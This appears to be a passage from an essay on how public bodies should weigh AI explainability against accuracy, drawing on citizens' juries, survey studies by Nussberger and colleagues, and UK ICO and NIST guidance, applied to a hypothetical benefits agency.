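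The choice of witnesses weakens the comparison between healthcare and other situations. The witnesses on healthcare included a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke patients, while those on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems, not job applicants or defendants. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, and real systems may differ much less. The two juries disagreed on recruitment, where the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems and 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the partial explanation.

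*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, which had more participants (2,475 in total) but gave them less time to think. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable, even if it was accurate, in each of 20 uses. The median rating was 4 out of 5 overall, with 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising photographs. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave similar answers.

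Another study varied the details of five uses of AI, such as allocating vaccines and hiring. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when resources were scarce. They still wanted explanations from systems that were 90% accurate.

Their answers changed when they had to trade accuracy against explainability. Nussberger and colleagues showed 112 people a slider that ran from a completely accurate system that nobody could explain to a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average, people chose a point closer to accuracy. A further 1,344 Americans, representative of the population by age, race and gender, did the same.

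People preferred accuracy more strongly when stakes were high or resources were scarce, which was also when they most wanted explanations. But these differences were extremely small in the larger study, and the effect of scarcity was no longer statistically significant when the researchers made the scarcity less noticeable.

The slider shows which way people lean, but not how many mistakes they would accept for an explanation. Few people would want a system that is "not at all accurate", however clearly someone could explain it. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

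Surveys about explainable AI can mislead if they don't mention a possible loss of accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a study in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them to give up accuracy for it. Doctors may also want explanations more than patients do, because they have to answer for the decisions.

Citizens can do more than choose from a list of options. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe a jury of Brussels residents that discussed an imaginary AI system for sharing out electricity during a shortage. The researchers wanted to see whether citizens could help work out the ethics of such a system, instead of being given principles from above. A jury like this could object to having to choose between accuracy and explanation, for example by asking why the most accurate system has to come without any explanation.

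### What a majority can and cannot justify

Public preferences are good evidence of how much people mind different harms. If the benefits agency assumed that everyone would rather have reasons than fewer errors, the juries' votes on healthcare would be a reason to check that assumption. Van der Veer and colleagues argue that a universal rule requiring explanations might go against both citizens' preferences and their interests.

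A vote can also give a public body a legitimate way to commit to one of two systems that are on a par. Claimants who would have chosen the other system could at least see that the agency didn't choose for its own convenience.

But the result may depend on the voting method. In the criminal justice case, the system with a full explanation got the most votes, 15 of 36. The other 21 jurors chose more accurate systems, with 13 choosing the one with a partial explanation and eight choosing the most accurate one. If those eight preferred a partial explanation to a full one, the system with the partial explanation would have won a run-off against the one with the full explanation by 21 votes to 15. It would probably also have beaten the most accurate system, by 28 to 8.

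A majority vote can't settle questions of fact, such as whether an interpretable model performs just as well. Jurors had to accept that more explanation meant less accuracy because the organisers built that trade-off into the question.

A majority also can't give up a claim that belongs to someone else. Most voters will never ask the agency for money, and they may reasonably prefer fewer errors to explanations for themselves. But if refused claimants have a moral right to reasons, other people's willingness to go without them doesn't cancel that right. Likewise, a majority that likes explanations can't make it fair to ignore the 60 extra people who lose their income. Rights exist partly to protect people from being outvoted, so someone who believes in a right to reasons needs an argument that would hold even if every survey showed that most people disagreed.

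The agency could avoid some of this by letting each claimant choose a system. On average, claimants would face a 5.4% chance of ending up wrongly refused with the opaque system and 6% with the interpretable one. Some would accept the extra 0.6 percentage points of risk to get reasons. Running two systems would cost more, and people might choose whichever they thought was more generous. Individual choice also wouldn't work for kidneys, because how a hospital selects one patient affects everyone else on the list.

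### What regulators leave to organisations

The organisation that uses an AI system often decides how to weigh understanding against performance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an influential framework for managing AI risks, which treats accuracy-related qualities and interpretability as separate features of trustworthy systems. Fazelpour notes that NIST calls on researchers to provide guidance on the trade-offs between such features, so an organisation can't expect the framework to specify how many errors to accept in exchange for an explanation.

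The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more specific about procedure. It helped to fund the citizens' juries, and the results informed its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The ICO's *Project explain* (2019), a report on research with the public and industry, found that the importance and purpose of explanations depend on context and that no single approach suits every case. In July 2019, the ICO told organisations to identify and assess the trade-offs and to balance them according to their sector, the social context and the effects on people.

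The ICO later said that organisations should have a process for weighing explainability against accuracy, security and commercial secrecy, which may include looking for technical solutions, according to Data Protection Report's *Algorithmic decision-making and the UK ICO's guidance on AI* (2020). Looking for such solutions is sensible, since the ICO thinks organisations often don't have to choose between explainability and accuracy, as Inside Privacy's *ICO publishes blog post on AI and trade-offs between data protection principles* reports.

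The ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* requires compliance with data protection law in every case. Beyond that, organisations have to balance competing interests, and the ICO considers "zero tolerance" of risks to people's rights unrealistic. This resembles the method of setting minimums, with the law as the minimum and anything above it weighed case by case. The benefits agency would have to notice the 60 extra refusals and look for a way to avoid them. If it couldn't find one, it would have to make the final judgment itself.

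But the agency has a stake in the choice. With the opaque system, 60 people would win their appeals, compared with 200 with the interpretable one, so choosing the opaque system would save the agency work and money. Officials can also use opacity as an excuse. Nussberger and colleagues describe officials who had put administrators ahead of frontline health workers for Covid-19 vaccines and blamed a "very complex algorithm", which was actually a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

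The agency should therefore supply the evidence but not decide alone what it justifies. A legislature could set the purpose of the benefit and the minimum every claimant is owed. Where the law leaves room for judgment, a panel that includes past claimants, some of whom were wrongly refused, could choose between the systems. The panel would need to know how many errors each system leaves after appeals, and what the agency would save by choosing the one that is harder to challenge.
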